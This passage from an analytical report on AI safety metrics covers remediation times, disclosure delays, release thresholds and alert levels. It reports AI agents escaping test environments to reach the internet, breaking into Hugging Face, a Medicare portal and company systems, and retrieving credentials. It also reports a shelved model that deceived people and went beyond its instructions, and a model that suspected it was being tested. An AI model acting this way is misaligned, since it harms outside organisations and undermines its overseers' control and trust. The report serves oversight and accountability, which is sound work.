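| Agents gain administrator control, 26 June | Rebuilt service goes online, 6 July | 9 days 5 hours |
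| Monitoring tool raises an alert, 27 June | Rebuilt service goes online, 6 July | 8 to 9 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | Rebuilt service goes online, 6 July | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| Monitoring tool raises an alert, 27 June | OpenAI blocks the hacking test altogether, 20 July | 23 days |

The five-hour figure measures how fast engineers work once someone has asked them to, but most of the delay came before anyone asked.

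Whether the problem recurred is also a matter of definition. Agents reached the internet again 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuild, through a different and previously unknown flaw. This counts as a recurrence if the indicator tracks whether agents stay off the internet, which was OpenAI's goal, but not if it tracks only the original flaw. The broader definition seems better for a safety indicator, because capable agents will look for another way out when one closes.

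A quick check would have missed the weakness. Agents made three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed each time, then succeeded 35 hours later. Before calling such a fix verified, a developer would need to have people or agents attack it about as persistently as the original agents did.

### What is known about three breaches

The table lists dates for the Hugging Face break-in and two others in 2026, one by an OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal and one by Google's Gemini at three companies. The dates for all three cases are incomplete.

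| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July | 19 June | May, day unknown |
| Detection | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | By 12 August | Unknown; the tester told AI companies in late July |
| Containment | Hugging Face: date unknown. OpenAI: tests stopped 19–20 July | Unknown | May, when the model stopped by itself |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September; read on 11 September | Unknown |
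| Public disclosure | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 23 September | 18 September |
| Fix | Software vendor's patch by 28 July; full rebuild unknown | Unknown; under way by 14 September | Unknown; "weeks" before 18 September |
| Verified fix | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recurrence | None published since 20 July | None published | None published |

Nobody outside the companies involved can calculate the time to a verified fix for any of the 2026 agent breaches, including the Hugging Face breach, which is by far the best documented. METR and Redwood Research's review left out the company's repairs. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's behalf.

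Even when the dates are known, the length of the delay depends on where the count starts. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its part in the attack. OpenAI says it found the connection on 20 July and went public the next day. Both accounts are correct, but the five-day figure includes the time OpenAI needed to work out that it was responsible. It seems fair to count that time against OpenAI, since its own agents carried out the attack.

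### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time: the agent gets into the portal.
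- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of earlier runs.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the flaw exists.
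- 19 September: nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and several national security bodies have been told.

The public heard on 23 September, when the prime minister announced it. That makes 54 days from breach to detection, 29 from detection to notice, and 13 from notice to publication. A government minister would naturally quote the 83 days between the breach and the email, and a company might prefer the 29. (The breach happened on 18 June in California, so a shared scheme should also fix the time zone.)

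The 29 days matter most because OpenAI knew about the flaw during that time and the agency that could repair it did not. OpenAI could restrict its own agents, but the portal was still vulnerable when Services Australia tested it in September. Anyone else who found the flaw in August could have exploited it. One breach can therefore require fixes from two organizations, and the second organization's time to remediation should be measured from when the first learns of the flaw.

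OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the handling of the incident. The company had waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit, since a vague early warning can send an agency looking in the wrong place, and agencies will soon ignore emails from a company that reports every suspicion.

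But waiting did not produce a full account in this case. The 10 September email said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If a month of investigation can still leave an error like that, the agency would have been better off with an incomplete warning in August and later corrections.

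OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its team for urgent review. If so, detection would have taken minutes or hours instead of 54 days. The company could test this by staging similar behaviour, and publish how long the monitoring took to page the team.

### Nearly two months, or more than three

Google told the public about the break-ins involving Gemini only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The delay is usually given as "nearly two months", which is Fischer and Presta's figure. They count from late July, when the testing company, Irregular, notified the AI companies whose models were involved. The break-ins happened in May, so the public learned of them between 110 and 140 days afterward.

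*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company with the same name as a real one, in a test that should have had no internet access but did. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It reportedly stopped once it identified its targets as real companies, so containment may have been almost immediate even though disclosure was slow.

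Google says it contacted the affected organisations but does not say when. This is the most important date missing from the Gemini column, because a company whose passwords have been guessed needs to change them whether or not the breach is public.

Irregular was responsible for most of the fix. It changed its testing process and says it resolved all known issues on its side weeks before Google's confirmation. The same weaknesses had led to incidents with other companies' models. If each developer recorded its own case, one supplier's process change would close several cases at once, and the average time to remediation would count that fix several times. A shared record of causes would avoid this.

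### What counts as a fix for a model

A bad tendency in a language model is spread across billions of parameters, so developers can't fix it by replacing a line of code, as engineers usually can with a software flaw. Instead, they choose among several partial repairs.

| Repair | What the developer changes | What stays unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Filter change | A separate program that blocks certain requests or actions | The model itself, which can still misbehave wherever the filter is missing or fooled |
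| Rollback | The version in use, by restoring an earlier one | The earlier version's faults, and the process that produced the bad one |
| Retraining | The model's behaviour | Situations unlike the training examples, and any new faults that the training introduces |
| Access limits | The tools, websites or users that the model can reach | The tendency, which can reappear when access returns |

ChatGPT provides an older example of a quick rollback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote a week later that it could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete about two days after OpenAI detected the problem and about five days after the release began.

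That speed depended on favourable conditions. OpenAI ran every copy of the model itself and had kept the previous version, and millions of users noticed the fault within hours. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, so even here the detection date is open to argument. The bad update had passed OpenAI's checks because none of the tests that could stop a release looked specifically for flattery. The rollback did not fix that gap, so it would have been too early to close the case when the update was removed.

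OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach with several repairs. It cut off network access in the affected research environment on 20 July and reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down by 23 July. It then found one more little-used version and shut that down on 29 July, so the breach was not fully contained until six days after it appeared to be. OpenAI describes retraining in its report as continuing work with no completion date. Because the repairs finish at different times, it makes more sense to date each one separately than to give the breach a single "fixed" date.

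Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to take down the old one, but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. A filter does not help much either, since whoever runs the model can leave it off. The useful figure for a released model is therefore the share of use that has moved to the corrected version. Suppose cloud companies handle 70 per cent of the use and all switch within a week, while the other 30 per cent never switches. The median time to remediation is then at most a week, but the 90th percentile is infinite.

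### Deadlines in software security

Software companies and their customers have worked with remediation times for decades, and long ago began to distinguish flaws by severity. A common scoring system rates each flaw from 0 to 10, with scores of 9 and above classed as critical. In 2019 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days of detection, and "high" flaws, the next tier, within 30.

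In 2021 CISA created a list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix recent flaws on the list and six months to fix older ones. A moderately rated flaw that attackers are exploiting can be more urgent than a critical one that nobody has managed to use, a difference that severity scores alone don't reflect. Similarly, an AI jailbreak circulating on a public forum deserves a shorter deadline than a worse one that only the developer's testers know about.

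In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline starting from OpenAI's detection would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before anyone at Services Australia could have known there was something to fix. If the 15 days had started with the email, the deadline would have been 25 September.

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in another organization's product reports it privately, gives the owner time to fix it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. OpenAI followed this practice with JFrog, the maker of the software service that OpenAI's agents had compromised, and reported the first flaw on 6 July. Willison (2026) noted on 28 July that JFrog's patched release credited OpenAI for eight separate flaws, so the first report led to a patch within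 22 days.

The practice starts the clock when the finder reports a flaw, because a human researcher who finds one has usually done no harm and has no duty to report it quickly. This leaves a gap for AI agents. When a company's agent has already used the flaw to break in, the company is both the finder and the intruder, so its delay in reporting should be included in the time measured.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 followed flaws on CISA's list and found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch was available. About 8 per cent were still open after a year. Mass exploitation typically became visible within five days. JFrog's customers were therefore safe no earlier than the date of its patch, and many were probably exposed for weeks longer. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when agents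 took control of one of its own servers through a recent flaw that was already public.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

AI has no settled equivalent of this system, and ordinary software flaw reports are poorly suited to AI. If a model encourages an eating disorder in one long conversation out of fifty, the person reporting it can't point to a faulty line of code, and the developer may be unable to reproduce the behavior on demand.

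*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that outside researchers report flaws in a standard form, that developers run disclosure programs protecting good-faith researchers from legal action, and that a shared centre pass each report to every company it might affect. Sharing reports matters because a trick that works on one model often works on others. The Irregular incidents also support sharing, since one tester's weakness affected several developers. But a centre holding reports of every unfixed flaw would attract attackers, so it would need to limit what each participant could read.

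Companies are also building their own systems. OpenAI plans severity-based triggers for escalating misbehaviour by its models and says it will decide who has the authority to pause a run, isolate a system or tell those affected. For training runs, it intends to set thresholds for when to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. These thresholds amount to severity tiers, and they would become a usable indicator if OpenAI set a maximum time for each tier and published how often it met that limit.

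In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law and proposed requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This duty would close a gap in reporting rules, because deadlines generally start at discovery and a company that never looks for incidents never triggers one. An expert quoted in the same article suspects that such rules would also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. That could well be true, and a lighter duty for developers of less capable models would partly address the problem.

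A day and a half of this year's Medicare delay occurred because nobody was reading an inbox. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and a requirement for a named contact on each side would be easy to include.

### Counting cases that are still open

Suppose a developer found ten safety issues this quarter. It closed six, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 days. The other four are still open after 30, 45, 60 and 90 days.

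The median of the closed cases is 6.5 days, halfway between 5 and 8. This is accurate but badly misleading, because it leaves out the four slowest cases only for being slow. Treating the open cases as if they had closed today is no better, since each will take longer than its present age.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each case for as long as anyone has observed it. At every closing time, it multiplies the share of cases still open by

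1 − (cases closed at that time ÷ cases open just before it)

| Day | Open just before | Closed | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 13 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 21 | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The median is the first day on which no more than half the cases remain open, which is day 13. That is twice the figure from closed cases alone. (Some software would put it halfway between 13 and 21, at 17. Either convention will do if the developer keeps to it.)

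The method is useful when some of the open cases are new. Suppose the developer found an eleventh issue four days ago and has not closed it. The issue counts among the open cases on days 2 and 3, then drops out of the calculation because its status on day 5 is not yet known. The share still open after day 13 becomes 51 per cent, so the median rises to 21 days. One new issue has moved the median by more than a week, which is a good reason not to set an alert level on a median from so few cases.

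Kaplan–Meier assumes that an open case of a given age is about as likely to close soon as other cases were at that age. This is reasonable when cases are open only because the quarter has ended, but not when the developer takes difficult cases off the list, for example by labelling them "accepted risks". Those cases should stay in the data as open.

The median from closed cases also looks worse when the developer clears its backlog. Closing the four old issues raises that median from 6.5 days to about 17 but does not change the Kaplan–Meier figure.

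No median says much about the slowest cases, which are often the most dangerous. A developer should report at least three other things beside it:

- The 90th percentile. Among the six closed cases it is 21 days. Among all ten it will be at least 60, because two of the cases have already been open that long.
- The number and age of open cases. Here there are four, and the oldest is 90 days old.
- The recurrence rate, meaning the share of closed cases that return within a stated period, such as 90 days.

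A developer should report the median and 90th percentile time to remediation separately for each severity level. If it fixes 95 minor issues in one day each and five critical issues in 60 days each, the median and 90th percentile across all 100 issues are both one day.

### Ways to shorten the time without fixing anything sooner

A remediation target gives staff a reason to work faster, but also to adjust the dates, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Three adjustments are easy to make, and a version of each occurred in the 2026 breaches without any intent to mislead.

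Closing a case early is tempting because open cases hold up other work. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day after the rebuild, and later said publicly that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The team that wants to restart work should therefore not be the one that declares the problem fixed. If the problem comes back, the case should also reopen with its original start date. Under that rule, the case repaired on 6 July would have been recorded as lasting weeks.

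Lowering a case's severity can turn a missed deadline into a met one. If critical cases must be fixed within 15 days and high ones within 30, a manager with an unfixed critical case on day 14 can gain 15 days by relabelling it as high. OpenAI judged that one of the four Australian incidents, involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. That may well be right about the data, but agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, which a criterion based on intent or behaviour would have covered. Developers should log every change of severity, with who made it and why, and publish how many changes lowered the severity and how many raised it.

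Adjustments to the date of detection are the hardest to police. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach dates detection from 19 July, despite the alert of 27 June. A developer can wait until it has confirmed a case and then backdate detection to the earliest alert or employee report that pointed to it. Measuring from every alert would be unworkable, since most don't lead to a confirmed case. Backdating would put detection of the agents' escape from their test environment no later than 27 June, and arguably in late May.

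A smaller problem with backdating is that a company that searches its old records thoroughly will find old incidents and report very long detection times. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of runs. A competitor that never looked would have a shorter average detection time. Regulators can reduce this penalty by judging detection times by when the incident happened, and by treating incidents found in a voluntary search of old records as a separate group. They should be much stricter about the time between finding an incident and telling the people affected, since the company controls nearly all of that delay.

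## Setting targets and alert levels for AI: capability thresholds and release decisions

A fast repair does little good if the harm can't be undone, for example once someone has released a dangerous pathogen. For harms like that, a developer has to decide in advance how capable a model may become without stronger protection, and what to do if the protection isn't ready. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described how developers could set risk thresholds beforehand, attach specific protections to each, and be prepared to pause if the protections were missing. Twelve companies have since published similar frameworks, but very few of their thresholds are numerical.

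### A risk threshold paired with a control threshold

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance would state a probability, a severity and a period, such as less than a 1 per cent chance per year of $500 million in damage. The American aviation regulator sets its tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, and that developers should publish their own until regulators do.

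Nobody can measure a yearly chance of catastrophe directly, so the developer translates its risk tolerance into thresholds for two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, is a proxy for the level of a risk, and a key control indicator is a proxy for how well a protective measure works. The thresholds are set in pairs, so when the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet the corresponding one. If it can't, development stops until it does.

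The paper gives one fictional pair as an example. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the developer must protect it at security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. Level 3 on the five-level scale from the research organisation RAND should keep out organised criminals.

The paper does not show the risk model behind this pair, but a simple one might be:

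chance of the damage = chance of theft × chance that the thieves then cause it

Suppose experts think that thieves would have a 15 per cent chance of causing the damage with a model that scores 60 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance with one that scores 80 per cent.

| Security | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of damage, model scoring 60% | Chance of damage, model scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
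| Level 2 | 20% | 3% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 5% | 0.75% | 2% |
| Level 4 | 1% | 0.15% | 0.4% |

With a tolerance of 1 per cent, level 3 is enough for the weaker model and the stronger one needs level 4. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

Theft is only one way the damage could happen, and Campos and colleagues divide the tolerance among risks. If the developer allots half of the 1 per cent to misuse through ordinary accounts, only 0.5 per cent remains for theft, and level 3 is no longer enough even for the weaker model. Misuse would need its own control indicator, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month.

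The test score is also uncertain. A model that solves 22 of 40 challenges scores 55 per cent, but if the challenges are a fair sample of such tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent. Campos and colleagues therefore ask testers to estimate the upper end of a model's ability, using as much effort as a real attacker would. They also want developers to repeat the tests during training and after release, because better tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

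The chances that thieves succeed are the least reliable numbers in my table, and they would be in any real one. If the 15 per cent should have been 45, level 3 would leave a risk of 2.25 per cent, more than twice the tolerance. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks in this way remains difficult. Even a poor estimate has some value, though, because an outside expert can dispute it.

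### How published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria derived from the Campos proposal. Additional researchers reviewed the initial scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

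Scores were especially low on the parts that make a threshold work:

- No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state how likely such harm could be before it became unacceptable.
- Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on numerical risk thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift was meaningful.
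- None scored above 10 per cent on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent.
- None scored above 50 per cent on a commitment to stop development if the controls fell short.

Security was a partial exception. Google DeepMind, for example, tied its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels.

These scores measure how closely a document follows one proposal, and the proposal and the assessment share some authors. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. A company may have better controls than it publishes, or may ignore the ones it does publish. Anthropic has since replaced the version that the study scored. But the absence of numerical safeguard thresholds is easy to check and doesn't depend much on the choice of criteria.

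When a company publishes a numerical threshold, it is easier to notice if the company later abandons it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Numerical thresholds also make frameworks easier to enforce. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation is hard to establish when the commitment is vague.

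OpenAI has since said it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). To make this a control indicator, the company would also need to report how often it meets the limit in drills. By the rule of three, about 300 drills without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit at least 99 per cent of the time.

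### Astra and the successor that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a real case of a model crossing a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for a "Critical" level of hacking ability, either of which is enough:

- The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
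- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level after expert-led tests in which it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Deciding what counts as "many" systems still takes judgement.

The matching requirement for safeguards is vaguer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and after release. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and refusals are only one layer of protection, but readers cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85 per cent would also have been sufficient.

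Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*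 (Gangwar, 2026) calls it a cancellation.

| Question about the standard | What is public |
|---|---|
| What did it cover? | At least deception and staying within the assigned task |
| Which tests did OpenAI use, and how many? | Not published |
| What result did the model need, and what did it get? | Not published |
| Did OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results? | Not published |
| What would make the model acceptable? | Not published |

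OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product in a competitive market is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a release. It is much weaker evidence about the next release. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how narrow it was or tell if OpenAI lowers the bar for a later model.

### Colour bands at American nuclear plants

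The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach in the oversight system it introduced in 2000. Nuclear plants report a set of indicators every quarter, and published thresholds sort the results into green, white, yellow and red. One indicator covers unplanned emergency shutdowns, known as scrams:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran in that time

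A rate of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours with three scrams has a rate of 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram would raise the rate to 3.5 and change the rating to white.

Each colour leads to a set level of inspection. A green plant gets only the routine inspections that every plant gets. A white result adds an inspection of how the plant has dealt with the problem, a yellow one adds a broader inspection, and a red one leads to the most extensive kind. Inspectors' findings also receive colours and count towards the response. The NRC can depart from the prescribed response only if a senior official approves.

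| | NRC colour bands | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The regulator | The developer |
| Form of the threshold | Mostly numbers | Mostly descriptions |
| Who measures | The plant, with checks by NRC inspectors | The developer, with some outside testing |
| Who decides the response | The regulator, from a published table | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight by a board committee |

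AI regulators could not simply copy the NRC's numbers. The NRC based the boundary between green and white on the industry's past performance, and the higher boundaries on estimates of how much the risk of core damage rose with additional scrams. Frontier AI has neither a long record of comparable models nor an accepted way to calculate the risk, so a regulator that picked a number now could easily pick a bad one.

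The fixed response would be easier to adopt. A regulator could require an outside inspection within 30 days whenever a model crossed the developer's own threshold, even before anyone agreed on a common one. This would give developers a reason to set their thresholds high, so the regulator would also need the power to reject them.

OpenAI has called for common thresholds where developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants to begin with how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

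### Alert lines for frequent failures

Once a model is in use, the developer needs alert levels as well as a release threshold. Suppose it gives an agent 1,000 new test tasks every month, and the agent has been exceeding its permissions in 2 per cent of them. If the tasks are independent, chance alone gives the monthly rate a standard deviation of:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

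Alert lines at two and three standard deviations above the baseline are then:

2% + 2 × 0.44 ≈ 2.9%

2% + 3 × 0.44 ≈ 3.3%

Following aviation's rules, the developer could investigate after one month above the upper line (34 or more failures) or two in a row above the lower line (29 or more). An agent that had not changed would cause a false alert in about 4 per cent of years. If its true failure rate rose to 3 per cent, the chance of an alert within three months would be roughly 70 per cent. If the rate doubled to 4 per cent, the chance of an alert in the first month would be about 85 per cent.

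### Why the same lines fail for rare events

Suppose the developer counts real break-ins to outside systems, which average 0.5 a month. For random events like these, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, about 0.71. The alert lines are at 1.9 and 2.6, so two break-ins in a month cross the lower line and three cross the upper.

On a bell curve, results that far above average would be very unusual. Counts of rare events do not follow a bell curve, because they cannot fall below zero and have a long tail on the high side. The correct chances come from the Poisson distribution, which describes random, independent events:

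chance of two or more = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

chance of three or more = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 1.4%

| Break-ins in a month | Actual chance if the risk is unchanged | Chance on a bell curve | Chance of at least one such month in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 9% | 2.3% | 68% |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 0.13% | 16% |

A developer that raised an alert at two break-ins in a month would have a false alarm in most years. Waiting for three would miss real changes. Even if the average doubled to one break-in a month, a month with three or more would occur only about once a year.

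Counting break-ins over a quarter helps a little. If 1.5 are expected, five or more would occur by chance in about 2 per cent of quarters. But for an event this serious, the developer should investigate every case and use the count only to look for a trend. More frequent precursors, such as blocked attempts, will usually show a change sooner.

### When the model and the test both change

Airlines rarely replace most of a fleet within months, but AI developers do something close to that, and a new model has no history from which to calculate an alert level. If the developer estimates a new model's 2 per cent baseline from 1,000 launch tests, the baseline is as uncertain as the monthly result. The upper alert line should then be at about 3.9 per cent instead of 3.3 per cent, so the developer is least able to detect a problem when the model is newest. Running 12,000 tests before launch would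 lower the line to 3.4 per cent.

Many developers judge a new model against a baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that this baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk keeps growing because each comparison starts from a new baseline.

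Total harm can rise even if every model is safer than the last. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If people gave Astra four times as much work as Sol, there would be about twice as many such events. A developer therefore needs a limit on total expected harm as well as on the rate per task.

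Tests also need replacing as models improve. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so that test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI was also concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a replacement from 20 recent flaws and ran both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on it. This allows the two models to be compared, although each flaw is worth 5 percentage points. A threshold of "60 per cent on ExploitBench" would still need a new number, because 60 per cent on the replacement may represent a different level of ability.

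Even an unchanged threshold is less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. Astra had low rates of misbehaviour in tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research. But Apollo, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, concluded that these results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often suspected it was being tested.

The worst harms have no past frequency on which to base a target. Ten years without an AI-enabled catastrophe would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly rate was below 30 per cent, assuming the risk stayed constant. Developers use capability thresholds instead, but Ziosi and colleagues note that these often omit external conditions. If criminals find a cheaper way to use a stolen model, the risk rises while the model's test score stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues list both tying acceptable risk to actual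 harm and comparing risks measured from different baselines as unsolved problems.

### Fixed limits, trend targets and "no worse than the last model"

A developer could require a new model to stay below a fixed failure rate, to improve by a set amount, or to do no worse than its predecessor. The three rules can disagree about the same model:

| Failure rate, old model → new model | Fixed limit of 1% | Halve the rate with each model | No worse than the last model |
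|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 15% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1.5% → 0.9% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.2% → 0.4% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A fixed limit is the only one of these that blocks the model in the top row, which is much better than its predecessor but still fails in 15 per cent of cases. It also stays the same unless someone openly changes it. But someone must justify the number, and a limit that looks strict today may be too loose for a more capable model whose failures do more damage.

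Trend targets are useful for common failures that a developer can keep reducing. They make less sense when the failure rate is already near zero, because halving it may require substantial resources, prevent very little harm and be impossible to verify.

A "no worse than the last model" rule is easy to apply and good at catching regressions. European transport regulation uses a similar principle for new systems. But the result depends heavily on the predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. A successor to Sol could have passed this rule despite failing in 40 per cent of cases, whereas a successor to Astra would not pass if it failed even once.

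The rule also has to cover models that improve in one respect and get worse in another. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. A strict reading of "no worse" would have blocked Astra's release, but a loose reading would let a developer accept any loss in exchange for any gain.

Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers could similarly use a fixed limit to decide releases and a trend target to drive improvement below it. A result within the limit but worse than the last model's would then require a written explanation but would not automatically block the release.

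### A complete indicator sheet

The sheet below applies this combination to the agent from the alert calculation. The numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would need to derive the 3 per cent limit from its own risk model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of test tasks in which the agent uses a file, account or system outside its permissions |
| Purpose | To check the claim that agents stay within their permissions, on which the release decision relies |
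| Calculation | Failures ÷ all tasks × 100, including tasks in which the model suspected a test |
| Data | 1,000 new tasks a month, drawn in the same way each time; an outside evaluator rechecks 100 of them |
| Baseline | 2%, from 12,000 tasks |
| Target | 1% by 31 December 2027 |
| Release limit | A true rate below 3%, shown by no more than 125 failures in 5,000 new tasks |
| Alert level | 34 or more failures in one month, or 29 or more in each of two consecutive months |
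| Owner | A named senior manager who is not responsible for the release date |
| Response to an alert | Within one working day, the owner informs the head of safety and freezes any expansion of the agent's permissions. Within ten, the owner reports the cause. If the next month is also above the lower line, the agent loses access to outside systems until the owner shows that a fix works |
| Response to a missed release limit | No internal or external release. The developer may retest only after a documented change to the model or its safeguards, and with new tasks |
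| Response to a real break-in | Stop the affected agents at once, tell the organisation concerned and investigate, whatever the monthly rate |
| Paired control | If the model can escape the standard sandbox in more than 10% of attempts, monitoring must block at least 190 of 200 staged escapes before they succeed |
| Changes | A new model gets a new baseline but keeps the same release limit. When the test changes, the old and new models both take the old and new versions |
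| Review | Every six months; the developer publishes any change to a limit, with its reasons |

The release test uses 5,000 tasks because chance would affect the result too much with only 1,000. With 5,000, a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would pass more than 99 times in 100, while one at 3 per cent would pass only about 2 times in 100. The rule on retesting matters because the 3 per cent model would have about an 18 per cent chance of passing at least once if the developer repeated the test ten times.

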